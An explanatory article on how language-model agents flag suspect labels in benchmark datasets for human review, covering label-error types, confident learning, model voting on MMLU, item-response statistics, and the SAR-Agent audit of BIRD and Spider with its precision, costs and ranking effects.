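# AI agents that flag suspect labels for human review in dataset audits

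## Label errors and why audits begin with flags

A dataset for training or testing an AI system is a list of items, each with an answer recorded as correct, called its label. In a test, a label is also called a reference answer, and the labels together make up the answer key. A label can be a letter in a multiple-choice exam, a tax bill, a diagnosis or a piece of code. People write most labels, programs compute others, and both make mistakes. *Annotation Error Detection* (Klie, Webber and Gurevych, 2022), a survey of ways to find wrong labels, reports that around 2% of the labels in well-known language datasets have turned out wrong, and sometimes more than 5%. A dataset audit is an organised search for these errors. Experts seldom have time to reread every item, so some auditors now have a language model check the labels first and flag suspicious ones, and people then decide what to do about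 them.

The running example from here on is a wrong label from BIRD, a test in which a model is given a database and a question in plain English and must write a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, to fetch the answer. One question asks which of California's state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 to 12. The label is a query that sorts the schools by a column named "Enrollment (K-12)". K-12 includes kindergarten, the year before grade 1, so the query counts pupils the question excludes. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, an audit of BIRD and a similar test, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) traced the error to a note that BIRD's annotators had attached to the question as background knowledge: "Grades 1 through 12 means K-12".

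### How a wrong label misstates a score

BIRD's scorer runs the model's query and the label's query and compares the results. In an invented example, one school has 40 children in kindergarten and 200 in the higher grades, while another has no kindergarten and 220 pupils. The label's query includes kindergarten, so it ranks the first school highest, with 240. A model that counts only grades 1 to 12, as the question asks, names the second school and is marked wrong, while a model that confuses K-12 with grades 1 to 12 gets the point. If the same school is largest by both counts, both models get the point and the wrong label doesn't affect the score.

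Label errors can lower or raise a model's score. If a test of 100 items has 6 wrong labels, each of which rules out the true answer, a model that answers every item correctly scores 94. To score 96, a model must give the same wrong answer as the key on at least two items.

Label errors also distort comparisons between models, because they affect some models' scores more than others. RuleArena Tax tests models on working out tax returns, using labels computed by a program. The program skipped the form's instruction to enter zero when a certain subtraction comes out negative. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) restored the instruction, which changed 27 of the 300 labels, and rescored existing answers from three models. Gemma 4 31B's accepted answers rose from 195 to 220 and Haiku 5.5's from 209 to 224, narrowing the gap between them from 14 answers to 4.

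Unfair marks can also come from the scorer. In another tax test, part of the LegalBench collection, Xiao and Cai found that the scorer deleted decimal points before reading an amount, so it read $259,487.13 as almost $26 million. After they fixed how it handled decimals and zeros, the three models' accepted answers rose from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91. The labels were fine, so an audit of the labels alone would have found nothing to fix.

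In current tests the distortion can be very large. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test that experts wrote for AI models. The physicists examined 98 questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, and blamed the question or its label in 86 cases, the grader in 4 and the model in 8. The model's average score rose from 47.3% before the audit to 78.7% after it. The two scores cover different sets of questions, because the physicists dropped the 86 faulty ones, leaving 116 of the original 202. Still, the original score was quite misleading about what the model could do.

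Label errors can also hide a model's real mistakes. When a few percent of a test's labels are known to be wrong, people may blame the test for the last few percent of a model's wrong answers. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised examples from fifteen popular tests to remove label errors and ambiguity. The leading models of the time still failed some elementary-school word problems, and those failures could no longer be blamed on the labels.

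### Wrong, ambiguous, unanswerable

The K-12 label is a wrong answer because the question has a correct answer and the label is something else. Other labels cannot be right because the item itself is flawed. If the question had asked only for the "biggest" school, it would have been ambiguous, since a school can be biggest by pupils, staff or floor space. BIRD has a real example in a medical database, where a question asks for the doctor's diagnosis but two tables have a diagnosis column. A question can also be unanswerable. If the database had held only K-12 totals, no query could have excluded the kindergarten children. LegalBench contains an item of this type, which asks for a conclusion about tax owed but omits the tax rates. All three types count as label errors here because the dataset records as correct an answer that the item does not support.

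The repair depends on the kind of error. A wrong answer needs a new label, and if nothing else changes, Xiao and Cai point out that the models' saved answers can be rescored. For an ambiguous item, Klie and colleagues suggest that maintainers correct it, remove it, tighten the annotators' instructions, or let the label record a spread of opinion instead of a single answer. An unanswerable item needs the missing information or must be removed. Adding information or rewording the question changes what the model reads, so saved answers are no longer valid and every model has to answer the item again. Removing items changes the test, and Xiao and Cai want any score on the reduced set reported with both the old and the new number of questions.

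The K-12 item is slightly harder to fix than it looks. If an expert corrects only the query, the note will still define grades 1 through 12 as K-12, and a model will now lose the point for following it. The expert would have to remove the note too, which would make the saved answers stale. Alternatively, the expert could leave the query alone and rewrite the question to ask about K-12 enrolment. Both repairs are defensible, but they produce different test items, and knowing that the label is wrong isn't enough to decide between them.

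Sometimes an audit can show that labels conflict but not how to correct them. PolicyGuardBench tests whether a model can tell if a record of actions broke a given policy. Xiao and Cai found 279 groups of items in it with identical text and opposite labels. Given only the text the model sees, the labels in a group cannot all be right. But the cause might be a careless annotator or a summary that left out the deciding detail, and the conflict alone does not show which label to change. Xiao and Cai left those items unresolved.

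### What it costs to read everything

The obvious way to find label errors is to have experts read every item. The best-known attempt on a large test dates from 2024, when language models were much weaker than they are now, and it covered only a sample of the questions. The test was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which nearly every AI developer reported scores. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025) drew 100 questions at random from each subject and had 14 experts review all 5,700. They named the reviewed set MMLU-Redux.

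For each question, the experts checked first whether the wording was clear, then whether the options were clear, then how many options were correct, and finally whether the correct option matched the label. Where they could, they found the textbook or website the question came from. They had to consult outside sources for nearly every question in the Global Facts subject, and for some questions those sources contradicted each other. The experts found errors in more than 9% of all the questions they read and in 57% of those on virology. After adjusting for the different sizes of the subjects, Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of the questions in the whole exam had errors.

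The experts had not read 8,342 of the exam's 14,042 questions. An error rate of 6.49% across the whole exam means about 910 errors. The experts had found a little over 500, so roughly 400 more would be among the unread questions. A reviewer would have to read about twenty sound questions for each bad one, and many of the questions need a virologist or a lawyer to check them.

The experts also disagreed about some questions, even after reading them carefully. Gema and colleagues measured agreement among three annotators in five subjects with many errors, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement on whether a question had any error was 1.0 for formal logic but 0.64 for human sexuality.

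### From agent to flag to expert

Auditors who cannot read every item need a way to choose which ones to read. In the audits covered here, they start with an auditing agent, a language model that checks labels, often with tools such as a database, code execution, or web search. The agent works through the items and flags labels it judges to be probably wrong, usually with a reason. For the K-12 item, the reason would be that the column includes kindergarten but the question does not. In a well-run audit, the agent decides only which labels to flag.

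The people who run the audit triage the flags, deciding which ones reach an expert and in what order. Triage matters most when there are more flags than the experts have time to review. Klie and colleagues distinguish methods that give a yes or no for each label from methods that give a score. With scores, someone also has to choose the cut-off above which a label counts as suspect.

In the next step, adjudication, an expert decides whether the flagged label is wrong, what kind of error it is, and what should replace it. For the K-12 item, Jin and colleagues looked up the definition of the term and found that the agent was correct. The dataset's maintainers then decide whether to publish the change. Xiao and Cai store each revision with its evidence and the dataset version it applies to, and they keep well-supported corrections separate from those that still depend on an open question.

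### Counting right flags and missed errors

Suppose a dataset has 200 labels and 16 of them are wrong. The agent flags 10 labels, and the experts find that 8 of those 10 are wrong.

| | Label wrong | Label correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 182 | 190 |
| Total | 16 | 184 | 200 |

The 2 flags on correct labels are false flags. The 8 wrong labels without a flag are missed errors. Precision is the share of flags that point to real errors, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Recall is the share of errors that the agent flagged, here 8 out of 16, or 50%. The base rate is the share of labels that were wrong before any corrections, here 16 out of 200, or 8%.

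The base rate is the share of randomly picked labels that an expert would find to be wrong, so it gives a baseline for judging how much the flags help. Here the expert finds errors in 8 of every 10 flagged labels, compared with 8 of every 100 picked at random. The base rate also affects precision. If the same agent audits a cleaner dataset, with 2 errors in 200 labels, and still flags half the errors and about 1% of the correct labels, it raises one correct flag and about two false ones. Precision drops to about a third, even though the agent is no worse than before.

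Gema and colleagues used MMLU-Redux to test how well language models find errors. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, reached the highest recall, 84%, when its prompt included passages retrieved from a search index. But its F1 score, an average of precision and recall that stays close to the lower of the two, was only 28 out of 100. That implies a precision of about 17%, or about five false flags for every correct one. An expert who followed those flags would have found errors not quite twice as often as one who picked questions at random. Flags became a sensible place to start an audit only once agents became much more precise.

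Even with a good agent, two things can go wrong. The first is that errors stay in the dataset because nobody looks at them. In the count above, 8 wrong labels remain after the experts have finished their reviews, and people are likely to trust the dataset more once it has been audited. Xiao and Cai say of their own audit that unflagged records "are not necessarily correct". In the physics exam, the experts saved effort by examining only the questions that the model had failed, so the other 104 went into the corrected version unread. If the model's answer to one of those matched a wrong label, the error is still there. The K-12 error would also survive if the agent took K-12 to start at grade 1.

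The other danger is that a reviewer trusts a mistaken flag and changes a correct label. Suppose a different BIRD question asks for K-12 enrolment and its label correctly uses the K-12 column, but an agent misinterprets "K-12" and flags the label. An expert who reads the agent's confident explanation before looking at the question may well accept it, because people tend to follow a machine's output too readily (automation bias). If the experts in the count above had accepted all ten flags, they would have corrected 8 labels and broken 2, and those 2 would have an expert's approval.

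## Flags from disagreement between a model and a label

The simplest way to flag a suspect label is to get an answer to the item without using the label, then flag the label if the two differ. For the K-12 item, a language model would read the question, write its own query and run it. If its query leaves out kindergarten, it may return a different school from the label's query, and the label is flagged. If the same school is largest by both counts, the answers match and the label error is not flagged.

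Comparing a label with a model's answer helps only if the model doesn't repeat the label's mistakes. An older family of methods uses a model trained on the dataset the auditor is checking, which is a serious weakness because the model can learn the mistakes in that dataset.

### Confident learning

The best-known of these methods is confident learning, which Northcutt and colleagues introduced in *Confident Learning* (2019; final version 2021). It uses a classifier, a model that gives each item a probability for every category on a fixed list. For scanned office documents, the categories might include "letter" and "memo".

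The auditor trains the classifier on the dataset's labels several times, holding out a different part of the documents each time, so that each document gets its probabilities from a version that wasn't trained on its label. The auditor then sets a threshold for each category. The threshold for memos is the average memo probability over all documents labelled "memo". If that average is 0.8, a document labelled "letter" with a memo probability of 0.85 counts as a likely memo and gets a flag. If a document passes the threshold for several categories, the most probable of them is taken as its likely true category. Tallying the labels against the likely true categories also gives an estimate of how many labels are wrong and which categories are mistaken for which.

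Separate thresholds matter because a classifier may be more confident about some categories than others. If it seldom assigns even a clear memo a probability above 0.6 of being a memo, a fixed cut-off of 0.8 would almost never flag a memo with the wrong label. The probabilities don't have to be numerically accurate, because the method depends on their ranking.

### A classifier that learned the errors

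Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, compared confident learning with a human check of every page in the dataset. RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, taken from documents that tobacco companies had to release in lawsuits. Its makers never defined the categories, so Larson and Leach wrote criteria for them. Seven undergraduate volunteers spent about two years checking the pages, and the project lead re-examined every label they rejected or doubted. About 10.5% of all labels were wrong, as were 31% of the "letter" labels. Most of the "letter" pages that received a new label were memos.

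Larson and Leach then ran confident learning on the 40,000 test pages, using eleven classifiers trained on the original labels. The human review had found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8% of these pages. Depending on the classifier, 40% to 57% of the flagged pages had such a label, so an expert who checked the flagged pages would have found bad labels three to five times as often as one who picked pages at random. But the flags covered only 10.5% to 22.8% of the bad labels, and the method's estimate of the share of wrong labels, 2% to 6%, was far too low.

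The reason is that the errors were frequent and consistent. If enough memos are labeled "letter", a classifier learns to label memos as letters with high confidence. A high score on this test therefore comes partly from reproducing its errors. LayoutLMv3, the most accurate of the eleven classifiers, had the lowest recall. It agreed with 94.8% of the test labels, although 11.8% of them were wrong or doubtful, so it must have agreed with more than half of the bad ones.

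Some scans contain only a notice that the image is not available online. These notices fit none of the 16 categories, but most are labelled "advertisement". The test pages include 54 of them, 43 labelled "advertisement" and 11 labelled something else. Every classifier that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for all 54. Comparing these predictions with the labels could therefore flag at most the 11 notices with other labels, and the suggested replacement, "advertisement", would also be wrong.

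Confident learning can still be a low-effort first pass when errors are rare and scattered, because the classifier then learns from mostly good labels. But an auditor usually doesn't know in advance what the errors are like.

### Taking the second answer from language models

A language model can answer many items from general knowledge and the instructions in its prompt, without training on the dataset's labels. This gives it less opportunity to pick up the annotators' habits, although its training data may include popular tests along with their answers. The usual procedure has four steps.

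1. The auditor writes a prompt that contains the item but not the label, and asks for an answer in a form that a program can compare, such as a letter or a 0 or 1.
2. Several models answer the prompt, or one model answers it several times, often with the wording varied.
3. A program combines the answers. It can count votes, or it can average the probabilities that the models assign to each possible answer. If a model's developer doesn't reveal the probabilities, the auditor can ask the question many times and use the share of each answer instead.
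4. The program lists the labels that the combined answer contradicts, drops those below a chosen number of votes or level of confidence, and puts the strongest disagreements at the top.

Experts then work down the list for as long as they have time.

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, tried this procedure on four datasets that test whether summaries, dialogue replies, factual claims and paraphrases are factually consistent with another text. They took 160 items from each dataset and had two older models, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, answer each item under four different prompts. They then averaged the probabilities, took the more probable answer as the models' joint answer, and used its average probability as the confidence. In one item, the source described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the text to check was "She is the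 nominee in 2016." The label was "inconsistent", but the models gave "consistent" a probability of 0.98, and the experts agreed with the models.

The experts were two of the paper's authors. They separately judged every item on which the models and the label disagreed, in shuffled order and without seeing the label or the models' answer. They then discussed the items on which they differed, which raised their agreement from 76% to 93%.

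The percentages that Nahum and colleagues report for each dataset imply that the models contradicted about 182 of the 640 labels, and that about 84 of those labels were wrong. Flagging every contradicted label would therefore have had a precision of about 46%. Precision rose with the models' confidence, to more than two-thirds where confidence was above 95%.

A high cut-off therefore saves the experts time but lowers recall. Nahum and colleagues also found label errors at lower confidence levels, even where the experts sided with the original label more often than with the models. Combining more models and prompts improved the balance between precision and recall. However, the study measured recall only over errors where the models disagreed with the label. Nahum and colleagues accepted every label that the models agreed with, so the number of errors that the models and annotators shared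 is unknown.

When labels are ratings, the auditor also has to decide how large a difference counts as a mismatch. SummEval contains 1,600 machine-written summaries rated from 1 to 5 on qualities such as fluency. Nahum and colleagues ignored differences of one point, partly because the choice between a 4 and a 5 may be a matter of taste and partly because counting such differences would have flagged more than half of the dataset.

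### Twelve models against the answer key

Voting uses the number of models that agree in place of a confidence score, and a stricter vote flags fewer labels. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) applied votes of different strictness to the saved answers of three models on MMStar, a test of 1,500 questions about images. The procedure flagged 23.9% of the questions when every level of agreement counted, and 8.9% when all the usable answers to a question had to agree on the same option against the label.

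In a preprint dated December 1, 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave twelve models 5,406 questions from the MMLU exam, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). Four models each came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Yue and Vance used the strictest possible vote, counting a question as disputed only if all twelve models gave the same answer and it differed from the key, which left 69 questions.

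One question asks what happens to US net exports and to GDP, the value of what the country produces, when someone in the US buys an entertainment system made in China. The answer key has both falling, while all twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. The models are right, because the purchase adds to consumption and takes the same amount off net exports, which leaves GDP unchanged.

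The experts who produced MMLU-Redux, the hand-checked part of the exam, had already corrected 34 of the 69 keys. Yue and Vance found errors in 29 of the remaining 35 and left 6 unresolved. The key was therefore wrong in all 63 resolved cases, and the models' shared answer was correct in 61 of them. One of the other two questions had no fully correct option, and experts chose a different option from the models on the second.

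Even if all 6 unresolved keys are right, precision would be 91%, far higher than Gema and colleagues got from the models of 2024. The 34 older corrections are particularly good evidence, because the experts who made them had read questions drawn at random and could not have been following these flags. The evidence for the 29 new ones is a little weaker because EconoTimes does not report whether the people who judged them already knew the models' answer.

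Recall was much worse. The 5,406 questions included 85 whose keys MMLU-Redux had corrected, and the twelve models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of those keys. The other 51 errors, or 60%, would not have been flagged. Under a unanimous vote, a question goes unflagged if even one model's answer matches the key. A model's answer may match a wrong key because the model makes the same mistake as the annotator, or because it has memorised the exam. Gema and colleagues raised the second possibility when they found models giving the answer in the key even though the key was wrong, which should be hard to do without having seen it.

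Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, found that models with similar overall accuracy still disagree on many individual questions in two hard reasoning tests, so two auditors who use similarly accurate models can flag different labels.

Agreement among models is weaker evidence on difficult material. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on medical exam questions and then had Claude Opus 5.5 audit the keys. The auditing agent chose its own answer before rating the key. A second AI reviewer, instructed to defend the key, then re-examined each flag, and the flag stood only if this reviewer also rejected the key. On 94 questions, all twelve models disagreed with the key and at least eight chose the same answer. The flag stood for 59 of these, and the reviewer's own answer matched the models' shared answer for only 45. No person checked these verdicts, so they do not measure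 precision, but they suggest that a large majority of models can be wrong together. Adding more votes does not remove errors that the models share. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), 79% of the unanimous answers on a very hard medical test were wrong.

### Suspicious patterns in right and wrong marks

Auditors can also flag labels using the marks that models have already received, without comparing the answers themselves. The crudest sign of a wrong label is a question that nearly every model gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an evaluation of models on statistics exams, checked for this before its main analysis. It compared the answer key with the original exam materials for each multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly, and found two wrong keys. The other questions with very low scores were hard, depended on an image, or referred to another question that the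 models had not seen.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, look for questions on which good models do no better than bad ones, or do worse. Suppose four models score 90, 80, 60 and 50 on a whole test. On the K-12 item, the top two leave out kindergarten and are marked wrong, while the bottom two confuse K-12 with grades 1 to 12 and are marked right. If the question were merely hard, only the best models would get it right.

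The mathematics starts from the usual practice of summing up a model by its total score. Truong and colleagues assume that the total contains everything the test reveals about a model's ability. They also assume that, for a model of given ability, success on one question doesn't affect the chance of success on another. The chance of a correct answer must then have the form

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(z − θ)),

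where θ is the model's ability and z is the difficulty of the question. This is the Rasch model, long familiar from educational testing. For any question, the chance rises as ability rises. It follows that models which get one question right should tend to get the others right too, and should have higher totals. If the marks on a question run against those on the rest of the test, something may be wrong with it.

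Truong and colleagues measure this in several ways. The item-total correlation compares the marks on a question with the models' total scores. The tetrachoric correlation compares two questions at a time. It assumes that each right or wrong mark depends on whether a hidden, continuous quantity reached a cut-off, and estimates how closely the two hidden quantities move together. Averaging it over all the other questions gives one number per question. Item scalability adds up how strongly a question's marks vary with those on all the others and compares the sum with what chance would produce. Low or negative values are suspicious on every measure, though the measures don't all flag the same questions.

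For the main experiment, the researchers used saved results from 40 to 91 models on each of nine tests, covering subjects such as school mathematics, medicine, AI safety and Thai-language exams. They ranked the questions in each test by tetrachoric correlation and had people review the 50 most suspicious. The reviewers included two licensed medical professionals, a native Thai speaker and a psychologist who specialises in mathematics assessment. On the best test, 84% of the 50 questions had a real flaw, and the share was lower on the other eight. In GSM8K, a set of elementary-school word problems, the flags led the reviewer to 16 faulty questions that an earlier revision by Vendrow and colleagues had missed.

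One flawed question, from the safety test, asks for a graphic-novel character who is a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", with "bird" as slang for a woman. The test is meant to penalise models for writing a negative stereotype, so a strong model loses points because it understands the request. Models that didn't know the slang wrote about actual birds and got better marks.

For this method, Truong and colleagues recommend using results from 60 to 80 models built by at least ten organisations, because similar models produce similar marks, which add little information. The method also works only on questions that some models get right and others get wrong. If every model gets a question wrong, its marks don't vary and can't be correlated with anything, so the method could not assess Yue and Vance's 69 disputed questions from their twelve models' marks alone. If a test mixes several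 skills, the method can also flag a sound question because it calls for a skill that the models with the highest totals lack.

These statistics also don't explain to the expert why a question was flagged. To provide an explanation, Truong and colleagues tried having a language model, OpenAI's o1, review questions before the expert did. It used the question, the answer key and several models' answers to classify the question as valid or invalid. For each invalid question, it gave the cause as ambiguity, a wrong key or faulty grading, with a short justification for the expert to check. On the first 100 questions of GSM8K, it identified invalid questions with 98% precision.

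That number is weaker evidence about labels, because most of the faults were in the grading. Around 30 of the 100 questions were invalid, and 93% of those were grading faults. In one, the correct total was seven dollars, and the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Only about one question in the sample had a wrong answer key, and one was ambiguous. The first pass was clearly good at spotting correct answers that a program had marked wrong, which is tedious work for people, but two cases are too few to show how well it finds label errors.

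### What a disagreement leaves open

A mismatch between a model and a label does not show which is wrong. *Evaluating ChatGPT-4 Vision on Brazil's National Undergraduate Computer Science Exam* (2024) re-examined ten multiple-choice questions on which the model had disagreed with the official answer key. When asked to reconsider, the model switched to the official answer on four. Three experts reviewed the other six. They unanimously supported the key on three and could not agree on a correct answer for the other three, so the review did not confirm the model's answer on any of the six. The model is old, and current ones would make fewer mistakes, but an expert who receives a flag still has to work out which answer to believe.

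A mismatch can also have causes other than a wrong label. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) compared official answer keys to find exam questions that had been reused in different years with different answers. Its program flagged 27 groups of such questions, but only 2 proved to be real conflicts when traced to the original exams. In 14 groups, the questions had come with different figures that the text version left out, so both keys could be right. Another 9 differed only in spacing or punctuation. In one group the exam writers had rewritten the options, and in the last the question referred to a patient described elsewhere.

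Flags based on models' answers have mixed causes too. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), which also selects questions by their response patterns, describes a question in which two options name the same logical fallacy but the key accepts only one. In another question, the key recorded for the test run rejected all 20 of a model's answers. In a third, the processed key is 12, although the original solution gives 6. A wrong key only needs replacing, but the question about the fallacy needs a new option or a second accepted answer.

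For the K-12 item, the flag would consist of two school names. An expert would still have to open the database, notice that one query counts kindergarten, and find the note with the annotators' instructions to count it.

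## Flags from agents that test a label with tools

An auditing agent with access to the database can do much of that work before the expert sees the flag. It can run the label's query, look inside the columns, count rows and attach the results to the flag, so the expert gets evidence to check as well as a rival answer. Jin and colleagues built such an agent, SAR-Agent (SQL Annotation Reviewer), for their audit of BIRD.

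For each item, the agent receives the question, the annotators' note if there is one, the label's query, and a description of the database's tables and columns. It then repeatedly writes a query that tests one part of the label, runs it on the database and reads the result. It keeps earlier queries and results in memory, so each new query can build on them. After at most 30 rounds, it stops and writes a report with verdicts on the label and on whether the question is ambiguous, its reasons, and a replacement query if it judges the label wrong. The agent used OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025.

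### Six queries about one label

Item 416 in BIRD is a question about what percentage of the cards without power in a trading card database are in French. The database stores the cards in one table and their translations in another, with a separate row for each language. The label's query joins the two tables, counts the French rows and divides that count by the total number of rows. SAR-Agent tested the query in six steps.

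1. It counted the cards without power and got 31,053.
2. It joined those cards to their translations and counted the rows. There were 128,569, so many cards appeared more than once.
3. It counted the cards without power that have a French translation and got 14,892.
4. It ran the label's query, which returned 12.98%.
5. It divided 14,892 by 31,053 and got 47.96%.
6. It wrote a query that counts each card only once, ran it, and got 47.96% again.

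The question is about cards, but the label's query divides by the number of translations. A card with eight translations adds eight to the total and at most one to the French count, so the percentage is far too low. The annotators' note defines the percentage as a share of all cards without power, which supports the agent's reading. CHESS, one of the systems on BIRD's public leaderboard, failed this item under the old label and passed it under the corrected one.

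An expert can check this flag by rerunning two or three short queries. This is worth doing because the agent's second step was slightly wrong. The agent's join kept cards that have no translation, which gave a total of 128,569. The label's join drops those cards, and its result implies that it divides by about 114,800. The agent's conclusion still holds.

Running queries shows an agent what is in the data, but not what the question means or what a term refers to. For the K-12 item, an agent can show that two ways of counting pupils give different totals, but it has to know that K-12 includes kindergarten. In Spider 2.0-Snow, the second test that Jin and colleagues audited, one question asks for the weather around a point at latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, which is in the Persian Gulf. The label's query passes the two numbers in that order to a function that expects longitude first, which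 moves the point to the area where Ukraine meets Belarus. The query runs without an error, and only someone who knows the function will see the mistake.

### What the agent found in BIRD and Spider

Jin and colleagues ran SAR-Agent on BIRD Mini-Dev, a selection of 498 distinct items from BIRD's public development set, and on the 121 of Spider 2.0-Snow's 547 items that have public label queries. Spider's queries are much longer, and its databases have about 800 columns on average, so the agent saw only the tables that the label uses.

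| | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Items audited | 498 | 121 |
| Items flagged | 274 | 79 |
| Flags that experts confirmed | 228 | 70 |
| False flags | 46 | 9 |
| Label errors after all checks | 263 | 76 |
| Average steps per item | 5.1 | 7.6 |
| Average cost per item | $0.44 | $1.11 |

Precision was 83% on BIRD and 89% on Spider, but these figures are less impressive than they look because the base rates were about 53% and 63%. The model fees were roughly $220 on BIRD and $135 on Spider.

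The final count for BIRD includes errors that the agent missed. SQL experts at Arcwise had already audited the same items by hand and reported 161 errors. SAR-Agent flagged 138 of them, and Jin and colleagues added the other 23 to their count. The remaining 12 errors in the count must have come from the last stage of the audit, when the experts searched for repeats of errors they had already confirmed. In the California schools database, for example, one column distinguishes schools from school districts. The annotators had marked it as not useful, so several of their queries about schools include districts, and an expert who has understood the error in one query can easily find it in the others.

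Most of the errors would have been hard to see without the database. In 152 of the 263 faulty BIRD items, the query didn't fit the data. In a student club's database, for instance, an event can have several budget rows, and some label queries fail to add them up. Nothing in the question or the query gives this away. A plain contradiction between question and query, such as including a boundary value that the question excludes, appeared in 77 items. Another 78 were ambiguous, and 28 rested on a mistake about the subject, like the K-12 note. (Some items had more than one kind of error.)

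Jin and colleagues counted a flag as confirmed if at least one of its stated reasons held up. A report with one good reason and two bad ones therefore counted as a success, although an annotator who followed all of it would make two bad edits. The study also did not measure how often the proposed replacement queries were right. The 83% is the chance that a flagged item is worth reviewing, which is what matters for triage, but it does not measure the accuracy of the reports.

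### Corrected labels, different rankings

To measure how the errors affected scores, Jin and colleagues drew 100 items at random from the 1,534 in BIRD's development set and corrected them with the agent's help. They changed 48 items, correcting the query in 41, the question in 19 and the annotators' note in 17.

In six items, Jin and colleagues also changed the contents of the database. Item 985 asks which driver had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix. The label's query sorts lap times as text, which puts a lap of 11 minutes before a lap of 2 minutes because "1" comes before "2". No lap in the real data was long enough for this to change the answer, so a system that made the same mistake would still score the point. They added an invented driver with a lap of just over 11 minutes, which the faulty query fails to pick as the slowest. They also rewrote the question, because the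 original didn't specify which year's race it meant or whether to give the driver's name or number.

They then ran 16 open-source systems from the leaderboard on both versions. The table shows some of the largest moves.

| System | Original score | Original rank | Corrected score | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 73 | 1 | 71 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 71 | 2 | 69 | 11 |
| GSR | 66 | 4 | 68 | 13 |
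| GenaSQL | 64 | 6 | 81 | 1 |
| CHESS | 62 | 7 | 81 | 1 |
| MAC-SQL | 58 | 14 | 75 | 5 |

On average, a system moved five places. The two orderings had a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The ranks exaggerate the change somewhat, because 12 of the 16 systems originally scored between 56 and 65 on 100 items, so a few items could move a system several places. GSR fell nine places even though its score rose. But the reversal at the top is large, with CHESS going from 11 points behind Contextual-SQL to 10 points ahead.

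The ten systems that ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gained 11 points on average, while the six built on other models gained 3. Since the auditing agent was also an OpenAI model, the corrections may favor readings that OpenAI models share. Another possible explanation is that several of the other six systems use models fine-tuned to write SQL, which may have picked up annotators' habits. SFT CodeS-15B, for example, lost two points because it counted duplicates as the original labels did. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

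Jin and colleagues also tried replacing only the faulty queries, leaving the flawed questions and notes unchanged. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.73 with the ranking after full correction when the agent wrote the replacement queries, and 0.59 when people wrote them. This doesn't show that the agent writes better SQL, because the agent wrote its queries for what the question should have said, while the people followed the question as written.

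### The experts had read the agent's reasons

Two of the paper's four authors judged each flagged item separately, and all four discussed any disagreements. They read the agent's report, because their task was to verify its reasons. They also looked up unfamiliar terms and ran their own queries. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, by contrast, the experts saw neither the label nor the models' answer.

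There is a good case for showing experts the agent's reasons, because without them an expert would have to repeat the whole investigation for every flag, and the audit would save much less time. A reason such as "14,892 of 31,053 cards" is also easy to check. The experts rejected 46 flags on BIRD, so they weren't approving flags automatically.

Reviewers can't test some of the agent's reasons with a query. Whether a question is ambiguous, for example, depends on whether a second reading is reasonable, and automation bias could easily sway a reviewer's judgement of that. Jin and colleagues didn't have anyone review a sample of flags without the agent's reports, so the size of this effect is unknown.

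The Arcwise audit independently supports about half of all 274 flags. Its experts worked without SAR-Agent's reports and had marked 138 of the 228 confirmed items as faulty, although sometimes for a different reason from the agent's. The other 90 confirmed flags, and all 70 on Spider, depend on the judgement of people who had built the agent and read its reasons. The published examples are concrete, so most of these flags are probably right, but the counts make the exact precision look more certain than it is.

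### Accepted once the agent finds no fault

In the audit, people made every final decision about a flag. Jin and colleagues propose a correction procedure for wider use, SAPAR (SQL Annotation Pipeline with an AI Agent Reviewer), that gives the agent more authority. If the agent finds no fault with a label, SAPAR accepts the label without human review. If the agent raises a flag, the annotator reads its report. An annotator who agrees with the report revises the item, with the option of using the agent's query after checking it, and sends the new version back to the agent. If the annotator disagrees, a SQL expert decides.

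The first weakness is that SAPAR has no step designed to catch an error when the agent passes the label. In the BIRD audit, 35 of the 263 errors were on items for which the experts had confirmed no flag from the agent. If the annotator believes a false flag, the expert never hears of it, and agreeing with the agent is easier than appealing to someone senior. Every revision also returns to the agent, so an annotator who wants to finish an item has a reason to write what the agent will accept. For the 100 corrected items, the researchers themselves went through up to three rounds of revision to reach agreement with the agent.

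The usual alternative to SAPAR hasn't worked well either. BIRD's annotators worked double-blind and experts then reviewed the results, but about half of the items in Mini-Dev still contain errors. SAPAR returns a diagnosis within minutes, while the annotator still remembers the item, and it spares experts from reading every label in 37 subject areas.

Rechecking a revised item is useful. Spider's maintainers reworded 71 of the 121 questions in July 2025 to make them less ambiguous. Jin and colleagues ran the agent on both versions and checked its reasons by hand. The share of faulty items fell only from 66.1% to 62.8%, and the rewording introduced new errors into six items. One revised question asks for the percentage of motorcyclist deaths but gives a formula for deaths per collision, which could exceed 100% if enough collisions killed two people.

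### Tasks made of several files

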